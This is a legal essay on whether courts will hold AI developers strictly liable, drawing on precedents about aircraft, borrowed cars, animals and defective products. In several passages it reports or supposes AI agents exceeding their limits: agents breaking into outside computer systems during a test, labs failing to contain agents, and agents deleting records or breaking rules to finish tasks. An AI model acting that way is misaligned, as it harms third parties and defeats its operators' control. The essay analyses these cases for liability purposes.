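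In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court declined to apply strict liability to ground damage from aircraft and sent the case back for the plaintiff to prove negligence. A newly converted plane had run out of fuel over Seattle and come down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 in damage. Section 520A of the Restatement (Second), published in 1977, supported Crosby. It made an aircraft's operator strictly liable for ground damage, and the owner too if the owner had permitted the flight. But Callow, writing for the majority, found no case that relied on that section. Only six states still imposed strict liability for such damage, and only on owners.

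Callow went through the six factors that the Restatement (Second) listed for abnormally dangerous activities in general:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm would be;
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

He accepted that a crash could do great harm. But he thought that careful operation, better technology and heavy federal regulation reduced the risk enough, and that aviation had become "an integral part of modern society".

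Crosby argued that test flights, at least, were different. Callow answered that the question was whether care could control the danger, not whether test flights were more dangerous than ordinary ones, and he again relied on the extent of federal regulation. This is probably the most useful passage in the case for forecasting a ruling on AI, because a developer testing a new model, like the operator of a test flight, doesn't yet fully know how its machine will behave.

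Brachtenbach dissented, pointing out that the same court had made a restaurant strictly liable for a wine glass that shattered in a customer's hand, and now required a homeowner to prove why a plane had hit his garage. He argued that a negligence rule is fair between drivers, who expose one another to similar risks and all benefit from the road, but that people on the ground bear the danger of a particular flight without benefiting from it. He also thought it absurd to expect Crosby to investigate an aviation accident over about $3,200. The majority's partial answer was res ipsa loquitur, a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself when such accidents don't normally happen without it.

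### What a forecaster can take from these cases

Courts kept strict liability for blasting, but New York never adopted it for boilers, and most states dropped it for aircraft within a few decades. New Jersey adopted it for toxic waste after a century without it. These cases contradict two simple predictions: that courts treat every frightening new machine as abnormally dangerous, and that strict liability always fades as a machine becomes familiar.

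Between 1922 and 1987 flying became safer, more common, more heavily regulated and easier to insure. Any of these could explain the change in liability, and the history doesn't show which mattered most. Legislatures had also created much of the strict liability for aircraft, so the twenty-three states are weak evidence about what judges do on their own. Published appeals also leave out settlements and the many activities that nobody thought to call abnormally dangerous.

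Section 520A also shows that a Restatement can be a poor forecast of what courts will do. The Institute adopted a rule specific to aircraft, but ten years later a state supreme court could find nobody who had followed it. According to Simons (2009), *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, the strict-liability chapter of the Restatement (Third) has one general section on activities and three on animals. None is specific to aircraft.

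### The present test and an ordinary office agent

The Restatement (Third) replaced the six factors with two conditions. The activity must pose a high risk of physical harm even when reasonable care is taken, and it must not be in common usage. Some states still weigh the six factors, so a very dangerous activity can qualify for strict liability there even if it is fairly common.

An office agent that reads email, books travel and orders supplies fails both conditions, and it would be little more likely to qualify under the six factors. Most of the harm it is likely to do is financial, and its deployer can remove much of the remaining risk with spending limits, restricted network access and human approval of unusual steps. It also does ordinary work for ordinary businesses.

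Suppose the same agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The harm is physical, but a strict liability claim would probably still fail. Under the Restatement (Second), strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and nobody would call office software abnormally dangerous because it might kill hospital patients.

English law is no more promising. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords kept the *Rylands* rule but limited it to extraordinary and unusual uses of land, and refused to apply it to a leaking pipe that supplied a block of flats. The judges also treated the rule as a protection for land, so it didn't cover bodily injury. The passer-by in case C couldn't use it, and the company in case B could use it only if a court decided that an agent sent over the internet had "escaped" from somebody's land.

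### The argument that frontier AI qualifies

Training or testing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is a much harder case. Very few companies can do it, and some of their leaders have warned of catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat developing such AI models like blasting or keeping a tiger, mainly because courts consider too narrow a set of choices when they apply negligence law. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court may ask whether a developer ran the standard safety tests, but is unlikely to ask whether it should have trained or released the model. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still create a serious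 risk.

Weil is more cautious about what courts will do. In his longer paper, he says that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, given the computing power it needs, so the dispute would be about whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. He thinks it does, but he accepts that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation" and is not the likely result of applying existing law mechanically. This concession deserves a lot of weight in a forecast because Weil is one of the theory's main supporters.

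His proposal also includes punitive damages, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, he would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well. The largest catastrophe these damages can account for depends on how often such near misses happen. If insurance can cover at most $1 billion per case and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the limit is $1 trillion. If there are only ten, the limit is $10 billion.

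Henson (*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, 2024) compares AI to nuclear energy, another technology whose creators admitted that they didn't fully understand how much harm it could do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes to a second layer of coverage. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators also give up their defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses. In return, the Act caps what operators owe. Henson would combine strict liability for some uses of AI with similar insurance.

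Congress designed the nuclear liability scheme, so it is better evidence of what legislatures will do than of what courts will do. Weil rejects the scheme's cap on liability, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims but not for discouraging developers from taking catastrophic risks. Henson's example is a hospital tool that favoured white patients over Black patients when choosing who should get extra care. It is a weak candidate for an abnormally dangerous activity, because careful testing can detect that kind of bias. She would also have courts drop two of the six factors, common usage and suitability of place, in AI cases, but a claimant can't count on a judge to do that.

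### The replies

The most influential judicial argument for preferring negligence to strict liability is Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided under Illinois law. A tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near the city. The railway that ran the yard spent about $981,000 on the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Posner refused to impose strict liability. He reasoned that tank cars leak because somebody maintains or inspects them badly, which negligence law already discourages. Strict liability is useful when care isn't enough, because it encourages people to move, change or reduce the activity. Posner applied this test to the activity of shipping the chemical, rather than to the chemical itself, which was certainly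 dangerous.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) applies strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to the best recent example, a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. He describes at least four breaches and says that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for one of them. But he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, better safeguards might have prevented the breaches, and Posner would have called that a negligence case. Porcaro also acknowledges that the doctrine has not traditionally covered stolen data.

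A better argument for strict liability is that several careful organisations had the same problem. LawAI (2026), an institute that studies law and AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within weeks of one another. If even a government safety body can't reliably keep an agent inside its test environment, reasonable care may not remove the risk. But all four may have made similar avoidable mistakes. A court would need expert evidence to decide between these explanations, and it would need much of the same evidence in a negligence case.

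Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case against strict liability. His views matter to a forecaster partly because he is helping to draft the American Law Institute's principles on AI. He notes that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to those who sell dangerous things rather than use them. A gun shop isn't strictly liable for a shooting, and a developer that releases a model would say it is in the same position. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

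The official commentary to the Restatement (Third) raises another problem for Weil's position on common usage. It treats electricity lines and gas mains as being in common usage, even though a single company may run them, because they reach most people's homes. A developer could make the same argument about a model that millions of people use, but less easily about one it hasn't released.

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer under strict liability would pay for all the harm its model causes but collect only part of the social value it creates. His example is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. Shavell's general answer is that governments should subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't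 help, because the developer would still save money by blocking that particular answer.

He also thinks negligence gives better incentives when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the developer has $10 billion, and spending $150 million on safety would cut the chance of disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. Under strict liability the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so spending the $150 million reduces its expected liability by just $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, and isn't worth it. Under negligence the same spending reduces its expected liability from $200 million to nothing if a court would accept it as reasonable care, so the developer pays for the safety work. Compulsory insurance could weaken this objection to strict liability by making more money available for compensation.

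Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most directly about whether negligence law can deal with a decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan thinks it can, because a more dangerous capability requires a stronger justification. When a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, he would let victims reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. His proposal resembles the inference that the majority offered Crosby, and judges could adopt it without declaring software abnormally dangerous.

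His objections are much weaker for internal testing. A developer that tests its own model is using it, so the protection for sellers doesn't apply, and the public isn't yet getting much benefit from the model. Callow's answer about test flights is also hard to apply here, because it relied on detailed federal rules for building and testing aircraft, and Ramakrishnan himself describes advance regulation of frontier AI as "anemic". The most promising strict-liability claim would therefore come from someone who suffered bodily injury or property damage because an unreleased model escaped from a well-run test.

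The chance that a US state appeal court or a federal appeals court will hold an AI developer strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity by the end of 2030 is perhaps 2 or 3 per cent. For the deployer of an ordinary office agent, it is well under 1 per cent. A suitable case may not arise soon, and an appeal would take years. A legislature could impose strict liability much faster by adopting something like the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that would declare frontier AI ultrahazardous.

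## Historical cases on the automobile as a dangerous instrumentality

American courts did not treat ordinary driving as an abnormally dangerous activity, even when cars were killing thousands of people a year, so drivers were liable only if they were careless. The long dispute was over who else should pay, because a careless driver often had no money and the person who had lent the car often did. Carpenter (1952), in *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine*, describes plaintiffs asking courts to extend familiar rules to owners who could pay. People harmed by AI agents have the same reason to ask courts to hold someone else liable, since software has no money.

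### Animals and the first cars

When cars appeared, judges already had rules for animals, which also move about on their own and sometimes hurt people. The keeper of a wild animal was almost always liable. In *Candler v. Smith*, a Georgia case about a baboon that escaped and trespassed on someone's land and car, the court presumed that the keeper had been negligent. The owner of a domestic animal was normally liable only if they already knew it was dangerous, and in *Taft v. Taft*, also from Georgia, the court applied this rule even to bulls, stallions and rams. The owner also had to know of the particular danger that caused the injury. The Georgia Court of Appeals explained in *Carter v. Ide* that knowing a horse has thrown a rider is not the same as knowing that it kicks. These three decisions are more recent than the first cars, but they apply much older distinctions.

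In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a mother argued before the Georgia Court of Appeals, among other things, that cars belonged in the same class as ferocious animals. She alleged that Percy Pybus, an unlicensed nineteen-year-old, had driven a borrowed car into a group of children playing in an Atlanta street and killed her son. She sued the car's owner and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. Judge Powell rejected the comparison. He wrote that people had to fear "the ferocity of those who drive them" and that, "until human agency intervenes", cars "are usually harmless". He also held that letting someone take a car does not make that person the owner's legal agent. A criminal court convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter, but the owner and the garage paid nothing.

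Many people feared cars at the time. Pearl (2020) reports in *Hands Off the Wheel* that mobs attacked cars in New York City at least thirteen times in 1904. Powell accepted that moving cars were dangerous and that regulation would be useful, but he left regulation to the legislature. A forecast that public alarm would produce a strict rule in Georgia would have been wrong, at least in 1907. Later courts overruled his decision, and Georgia now makes some owners pay when a relative drives the family car carelessly.

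### Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson

In April 1914 Elliott Barrow, the cashier of the Southern Cotton Oil Company, drove a company car into Pensacola, Florida. The company let him take it every day to do its banking and shipping and to get his lunch. After lunch he went to pick up a young woman he often drove to her office, a trip that had nothing to do with the company. She asked him to fetch her raincoat from a nearby house, and on the way he hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle. The local manager knew about the regular lifts and had not objected, but nobody had approved the trip for the raincoat.

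Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job. Fetching a friend's raincoat was hardly part of Barrow's job, and the trial judge directed a verdict for the company. The Florida Supreme Court (1917) reversed by three votes to two, holding that a jury should decide whether Barrow had been acting within the authority the company gave him. Justice Ellis dissented, arguing that Barrow had been working for "the young woman of his dreams" and that a corporation could have no interest in such an errand.

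A second jury awarded Anderson $7,500 plus interest. The company appealed, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the award in *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), again by three votes to two. This time the majority asked only whether the company had let Barrow have the car, not whether he was on company business.

The majority maintained that it was applying an established principle to the automobile. Courts had first applied the principle to fire, flood water and poisons, and later to loaded guns, explosives, locomotives and streetcars. A railway could not escape liability by showing that its engine driver had disobeyed orders, because a company that entrusts such a machine to someone remains responsible for it. A car was more dangerous than a train in one respect, since people can keep off the rails but cannot know where a car will turn.

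The company relied on rulings elsewhere that cars were not dangerous in themselves. The majority agreed that a car in a garage is almost harmless, but thought this irrelevant because lawsuits arise from cars in use. Powell had made the same observation in Georgia but reached the opposite result.

The majority also used statistics. By 1919 cars were killing 420 people a year in the county around Chicago, more than railways and streetcars combined. A leading textbook had called it a mistake to think cars dangerous, and its first edition relied on Chicago figures from 1905, when cars caused only five of the 3,482 deaths reported to the coroner.

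The majority also reasoned that Florida's legislature would not have required number plates, working brakes, lights and licensed chauffeurs if cars were harmless. The judges in the 1987 aircraft case instead treated regulation as a sign of safety, so new safety rules for AI could help either side in court.

The Florida majority discussed a lawyer named Babbitt, who had written that courts were refusing to call cars dangerous because cars had become popular. The majority thought this naive, but Babbitt's explanation predicted what courts outside Florida would do better than the majority's reasoning did.

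Ellis dissented again. Anderson had argued his case as one about an employee at work, and Ellis thought Anderson should win or lose on that basis. He accepted that there might be good reasons to make car owners pay for harm caused by anyone they lent a car to, but "the court should not outstrip the lawmaking body".

Florida's new rule was insecure for decades. According to Carpenter, the same court said in 1925 and 1926 that the rule applied only to employers and other principals, and denied having meant to depart from respondeat superior. In *Herr v. Butler* (1931), the court held an owner liable for a borrower's negligence, but one judge felt it necessary to explain why he would not overrule the 1920 decision. The court settled the matter in 1947, when it held a car rental company liable for a customer's driving and overruled three earlier decisions. Someone who checked a forecast in 1926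 would have concluded that Florida had abandoned the broad rule.

### How other states reached the owner

No other state's courts adopted Florida's rule for cars, but many held owners liable on narrower grounds. The most common was the *family purpose doctrine*, which makes the head of a household liable when a relative negligently drives the family car. Courts usually presented it as agency law. According to *Family Purpose Doctrine*, a guide to Arizona law, that state's supreme court reasoned in 1919 that a parent who provides a car for the family's pleasure makes the family's driving "his affair or business", so a daughter driving to a dance is acting as her father's legal agent. Judges knew this reasoning was strained. Carpenter quotes a Tennessee court that in 1918 put practical justice ahead of "some esoteric theory concerning the law of principal and agent".

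Legislatures made owners liable more directly, through *owner-consent statutes*. New York's statute makes the owner liable for the negligence of anyone who uses the car with the owner's express or implied permission. Some of these statutes cap the owner's liability, as California's does at $15,000 for one injured person and $30,000 for one accident.

A few states changed what the parties have to prove. Connecticut presumes that a driver was acting as the owner's legal agent unless the owner shows otherwise. Illinois has a similar presumption, and Michigan presumes that close relatives had the owner's permission to drive.

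Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Imputing Contributory Negligence of Driver to Vehicle Owner* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in April 2019, makes a count possible. The chart omits laws that apply only to drivers who are minors.

| Rule | Who pays for a careless driver | Who made the rule | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instrumentality doctrine | Anyone who owns a car and lends it | Courts | 1 (Florida) |
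| Family purpose doctrine | The head of the household | Courts in 17 states, the legislature in Nevada | 18 |
| General owner-consent statute | Anyone who owns a car and permits its use | Legislatures | 7, plus the District of Columbia |
| None of these | The owner, only on other grounds such as employment or the owner's own carelessness | | 24 |

The count of family purpose states includes New Jersey, whose version is qualified, and Missouri, where the chart cites only a 1927 decision. The encyclopedia entry *Family Car Doctrine* puts the total at about twenty. The law firm's introduction lists eleven states with some form of owner liability statute, but four lack a general one: Florida's rule came from judges, Connecticut has its presumption, Nevada's statute covers only relatives, and Maine's laws cover only minors, rental companies and impaired drivers.

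One state in fifty has a court-made rule that covers everyone who lends a car, and about a third have one limited to families. Including legislation, slightly more than half the states hold at least some owners liable even if they were not at fault and did not employ the driver. These counts are the closest thing to a base rate for how courts respond when a new machine injures strangers and its operator can't pay. They suggest that judges are more likely to extend an existing legal category slightly than to create a broad new one.

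State courts read one another's decisions, so the fifty outcomes are not independent. The chart shows the law in 2019 and understates how many courts ever tried the family rule, since New Hampshire later dropped it and Minnesota replaced it with a statute. The changes also took decades, so the chance that a particular state will act within five years is far lower than one would infer from the totals.

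After courts stretch a legal category, they can be slow to restore its original limits. In 2011, the parents of a young driver asked the Arizona Supreme Court to abolish the family purpose doctrine, partly because the state now required insurance that covered anyone driving with permission. The court refused, according to *Young v. Beck*, a summary by the law firm JSH.

### Later machines, caps and exemptions

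Florida's courts kept extending the doctrine to new machines. It already covered trucks, buses and tow-motors (small vehicles for hauling loads) when *Meister v. Fisher* added golf carts in 1984. Farm tractors followed in 2012 and the loader in 2018. Each time, the court could compare the new machine with a similar one. In the loader case, the injured man's expert calculated the machine's momentum and compared it with that of machines already covered. Quince used a law dictionary's definition of a motor vehicle as a self-propelled, wheeled conveyance that does not run on rails. Everything the court accepted was a powerful physical machine, so extending the doctrine to a robot would be a much smaller step than extending it to a purchasing program.

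While courts extended the doctrine to more machines, legislators limited who could be held liable under it and for how much. The Florida Supreme Court (2023) lists the main changes. In 1986 the state legislature exempted long-term car lessors, and in 1999 it capped the liability of short-term lessors and individual owners. In 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which forbids states to make car rental companies vicariously liable for their customers' driving, though a company can still be liable for its own negligence. The law firm Carlton Fields notes that in 2011 the Florida Supreme Court accepted that the federal law overrides the state's doctrine.

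Legislators responded even faster to the loader ruling. The court issued it in September 2018, and by the end of April 2019 the Florida House of Representatives had voted 83 to 32 for a bill to protect companies that lease out "special mobile equipment", such as earthmoving machines. Under the bill, which the governor approved, the company is protected if its lease requires the customer to carry insurance, for example $750,000 of combined cover for injuries and property damage. The protection holds even if the customer lets the policy lapse. A loader is still a dangerous instrumentality, but a company in the position of Newton's defendant can now avoid liability by including this requirement in its lease.

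If a court made the commercial suppliers of AI agents liable without fault, its ruling might be reversed just as quickly. Reversal could also take decades, since Congress didn't relieve Florida's car rental companies of liability until 58 years after the 1947 decision. Judges have also become more cautious. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023) described *Emerson v. Lambert*, which found that a mother who had lent the family car was not liable, as limiting the doctrine "once again".

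### Comparing an AI agent with a borrowed car

An AI agent could take the place of either the driver or the car. If a company lets an agent steer its delivery robot, the agent is in Barrow's position as driver. The oil company conceded that Barrow was negligent, but software cannot be negligent in law. Despite the doctrine's name, Carpenter found no case of this kind in which the victim could win without proving negligence. The claim against the company therefore fails for the same reason as one under respondeat superior.

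If we treat the agent as the car and the user as the driver, a firm that supplies an agent might have to pay when a user carelessly tells the agent to delete old records without checking whose they are. This analogy fits the doctrine better, but it doesn't help a victim when the user took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway.

The ownership requirement also makes the doctrine hard to apply to AI agents. Florida's rule covers people who hold title to a vehicle or have another identifiable property interest in it, such as a lease. A business that subscribes to an AI agent usually has permission to use a service but no property interest in the agent. The developer owns the model, but Carpenter notes that the doctrine applies only when the driver takes the car out of the owner's possession. If the model runs on the developer's servers, it never leaves the developer's possession.

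AI agents also threaten a different kind of harm, mostly the loss of money or data. The majority in 1920 relied on coroners' figures, and later Florida judges have justified the doctrine by a machine's capacity for "death or destruction". No machine is on Florida's list because it caused financial or data loss, though a lawyer could argue that wiping a database is destruction.

A claimant might reply that these differences are superficial, and that owners are liable because they gave someone else a power they could not fully control. The 1920 opinion supports this reading, since the majority wrote that the company, by giving Barrow the car, put it in his power "to mismanage it". The court explained in *Rippy v. Shepard* that Florida owners are also liable when a borrower ignores their restrictions, unless the disobedience amounts to theft or conversion. If courts applied that rule to AI,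 a deployer could not escape liability by showing that its agent had ignored its permission settings. The Florida Supreme Court has also said that whoever creates the danger by entrusting a car to someone is best placed to ensure that the damage can be paid for. This is at least as true of a company that deploys an agent, since the company can buy insurance and a stranger can't know that the agent exists.

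This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is too broad to describe the law as it stands. The 1920 majority quoted a Mississippi decision which pointed out that an axe or a scythe can also kill, yet no court would make an employer pay merely for giving one to an employee. The instrument must be apt to cause serious injury in ordinary use. An agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps might meet that condition, but one that books restaurants would not. Over the past century, no court in the other 49 states has adopted the entrustment argument for cars, even though cars kill large numbers of people.

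Courts that reject the dangerous instrumentality doctrine do accept a weaker rule, *negligent entrustment*, which makes an owner liable for carelessly lending a car to someone plainly unfit to drive, such as a drunk. A company that gives network passwords to an agent it knows to be unreliable has done much the same thing. Anyone the agent harms could rely on the company's own negligence and would not have to argue that software is like a car.

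### Whether horses are a better comparison

Powell and the Florida majority disagreed about cars, but both distinguished them from animals in the same way. The majority said that a wild animal or a stick of dynamite can injure someone without immediate human help, whereas a car needs a driver. By that test, an AI agent that is already running looks more like a wild animal than a car.

*Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that horses are the best comparison for self-driving vehicles, better than elevators, autopilots or human beings. A horse perceives its surroundings, sometimes misunderstands them, and does something dangerous that its rider never wanted. An AI agent that breaks in when it encounters a login page fits the same description.

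*Horse Cases, the Cheapest Cost Avoider Rule* (Barabander, 2021) examines what courts did when a rented or purchased horse injured its rider. Barabander finds that they generally put the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, which depended on who knew more about the horse and who could control it. A man who had ridden a horse six times and knew that it tended to bolt lost his claim. But when a stable recommended a horse as safe to a first-time rider and it kicked violently and ran off, the court ordered a new trial because the stable should have looked into the horse's character. Barabander concludes that the manufacturer of a highly automated vehicle will almost always be liable, because it knows and controls far more than the passenger. He assumes the comparison with horses is reasonable and doesn't try to prove it.

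These cases would help with a dispute between a user and a supplier. A user who keeps using an agent after twice seeing it delete the wrong files is in much the same position as the man on the bolting horse. The cases would help less with disputes involving strangers, who have never had a chance to learn anything about the agent.

The important rule for strangers is in the Restatement (Third), under which an owner who knows or has reason to know that an animal is abnormally dangerous for its kind is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Knowledge may be easier to prove for software than for horses, whose tempers vary from one animal to the next. Copies of a model share most of their tendencies, so a single published incident can put a developer on notice about all of them.

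The rule requires knowledge of the particular danger, though. Knowing that a horse throws riders does not count as knowing that it kicks, so knowing that an agent invents facts would not count as knowing that it breaks into computers. If most capable agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, a judge might call that normal for agents and decline to apply the rule, as courts have done with the temper of bulls. The Restatement's rule also covers only physical harm, and no court is bound to extend the law on livestock to software. Powell's refusal to extend it to cars is weak authority against the comparison, because he relied on the need for a human driver, but it shows that a judge may find the argument odd.

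### Cases C and B

The delivery robot in case C, which broke a passer-by's leg, has a fair chance of counting as a dangerous instrumentality in Florida. It moves on wheels under its own power and works among pedestrians, and the courts have already held that golf carts qualify, although a small and slow enough robot might not. If a remote supervisor carelessly failed to stop the robot, its owner could be liable even if the supervisor worked for another company. The 2019 exemption probably wouldn't protect a company that had leased out the robot, because it excludes machines whose main purpose is to carry people or goods. It is less clear whether the Graves Amendment applies to a robot on the pavement.

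If nobody was supervising the robot, the passer-by would have to persuade the court to treat the agent's steering as negligence. New York's owner-consent statute has the same gap, since it refers to negligence by a "person". There is perhaps a 2 to 4 per cent chance that a Florida appeal court will, by the end of 2030, apply the doctrine to a machine operated by an AI system without finding any human negligent. The passer-by can also sue the manufacturer, which will probably be easier. American courts have increasingly allowed strangers to do this since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916.

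The comparison with a car is much less useful in case B, the break-in. The agent is not a physical machine, the user probably doesn't own it, and nobody suffered bodily injury. The user set a routine task, so there may be no equivalent of a careless driver. The chance that any American appeal court will apply the dangerous instrumentality doctrine to such a loss by the end of 2030 is well under 1 per cent.

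The rule on animals gives the company whose data was destroyed a somewhat better argument. The company would have to prove that the developer or deployer already knew that agents of this kind break into systems when something blocks them. Several AI developers disclosed containment failures in 2026 and would find that knowledge hard to deny. But if the developer knew and released the agent without adequate safeguards, the company can allege ordinary negligence and doesn't need the animal rule.

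## Historical cases on dangerous products and manufacturers' liability

The passer-by in case C can sue the robot's manufacturer even though she never bought anything from it. That right comes largely from an old exception for "inherently dangerous" products. Manufacturers were once liable only to their own customers, but New York's highest court gradually widened the exception until it replaced that rule. AI developers seldom have contracts with the strangers their agents harm, so this history is more directly relevant to them than the history of liability for reservoirs or borrowed cars.

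### From a mail coach to a motor car

In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a contractor had agreed with the English postmaster-general to keep a mail coach in repair. The coach broke down and injured its driver, who sued the contractor. The Court of Exchequer rejected the claim because the two men lacked *privity*, meaning a contract with each other. Lord Abinger reasoned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, with "the most absurd and outrageous consequences, to which I can see no limit".

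In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court accepted the rule that a careless maker or seller was liable only to the person he had contracted with, but it made an exception. A dealer in medicines had labelled a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion. A druggist bought it in good faith and used it in a prescription, which poisoned the patient. The court held the dealer liable because his carelessness had put life in imminent danger. Chief Judge Ruggles added that someone who built a wagon badly would still not be liable to a stranger who later hired it and was injured.

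The next two claimants lost. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), a small wheel on a circular saw broke. The maker had pointed out its flaw to the buyer, who wanted something cheap, and the wheel had lasted five years. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), Harvey Losee sued the manufacturer of the boiler that had landed on his property. The court thought the risk too remote, partly because the buyer had tested the boiler.

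The court then began to expand the exception. In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), it held a contractor liable to the family of a painter who fell from a badly built scaffold ninety feet high. It later allowed claims over an exploding bottle of aerated water and, in *Statler v. Ray* (1909), over a restaurant's exploding coffee urn. The exception now covered products with a harmless purpose that could injure people if carelessly made.

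Cardozo (1916) reviewed all these decisions in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. Donald MacPherson was in a Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick hadn't inspected the wheel, which it had bought from a supplier whose previous 80,000 wheels had shown no such defect. The company argued that the exception covered only things normally used to injure or destroy. Cardozo replied that the scaffold and urn cases had already removed that limit. In his view, a manufacturer had to take care if a product was reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and if the manufacturer knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. Many ordinary products meet both conditions, so little remained of the old rule.

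Chief Judge Bartlett dissented. The car had been going only eight miles an hour, and he thought its broken wheel was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage, for which people who had no contract with the maker had no claim. In his view, the legislature should make any change to the law. The trial judge had told the jury that a car "is not an inherently dangerous vehicle", but Cardozo upheld the verdict and dismissed the dispute over wording as "verbal niceties".

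### Levi's account and how long the change took

Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who later became US attorney general, made these cases his main example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He described a legal category as passing through three stages. Judges first compare cases and try out phrases until one is accepted. They then treat the phrase as fixed and sort new cases into or out of the category. Eventually the category holds so many unlike things that its name no longer helps them decide cases, and they abandon it. The category "inherently dangerous" had reached the last stage by the time it could cover a coffee urn.

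Levi also stressed that a later judge may discard a fact that an earlier judge thought essential. In 1852 belladonna's being a poison seemed to matter, but by 1916 it mattered only that the dealer could have foreseen harm to somebody other than his customer. A forecaster who applies a rule as its first judge stated it will therefore tend to underestimate how broadly later judges may apply it.

The change took 64 years in New York, from *Thomas* to *MacPherson*, and 90 years in England, from *Winterbottom* to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). In *Donoghue*, a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, and Lord Macmillan drew on both American decisions in ruling for her. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) documents how New York's intermediate appeal courts slowed the new rule after 1916 and how courts in Massachusetts and Mississippi resisted it. Massachusetts gave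 up the privity requirement for negligence in 1946 and Mississippi in 1966.

Someone forecasting in 1873, after the saw and boiler cases, would have expected the exception to stay small. In March 1915, the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled for Cadillac in a case about a defective car wheel that was nearly identical to *MacPherson*, so a forecaster who relied on the latest and most similar decision would have got *MacPherson* wrong. The decisions of New York's highest court since 1882 were a better guide.

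That lesson overstates how likely exceptions are to grow, because the series of cases behind it became famous for its neatness. The philosopher Hunt observes in *Reason and Precedent in the Law* that writers usually present the series as a classic example of legal reasoning. Florida's rule on borrowed cars was also a bold extension of an old category, but no other state's courts followed it.

### Strict liability and the partial retreat from it

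MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been negligent. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and most of the California Supreme Court let the jury infer negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the requirement to prove negligence. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* quotes Traynor's proposal that a manufacturer incur "an absolute liability" when a defect in a product it has marketed injures someone.

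No other judge joined Traynor's opinion. Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), he wrote the unanimous decision that made his view law. The case involved a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head. The American Law Institute followed in 1965 with section 402A of the Restatement (Second), which makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm to users, consumers and their property from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the seller took all possible care. Most states had adopted section 402A or something similar by the late 1970s, but almost none followed the Institute's section on aircraft. Section 402A left open whether bystanders could sue, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that they could.

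The Restatement (Third) of 1998 partly returned to fault-based liability. It keeps strict liability for a *manufacturing defect*, where an item departs from its intended design, such as when one kettle in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked handle. A *design defect* affects every item made to the same plan. To prove one, the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to proving that the manufacturer designed the product carelessly. Gifford calls this history the "rise and fall" of strict product liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* opens by correcting an earlier essay that overlooked the change.

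California never adopted the new design test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many AI developers are based in California, so this difference could decide some cases.

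### Whether software is a product

Product liability in the United States and England traditionally covers tangible goods, not services, so it is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a developer's servers than to a robot.

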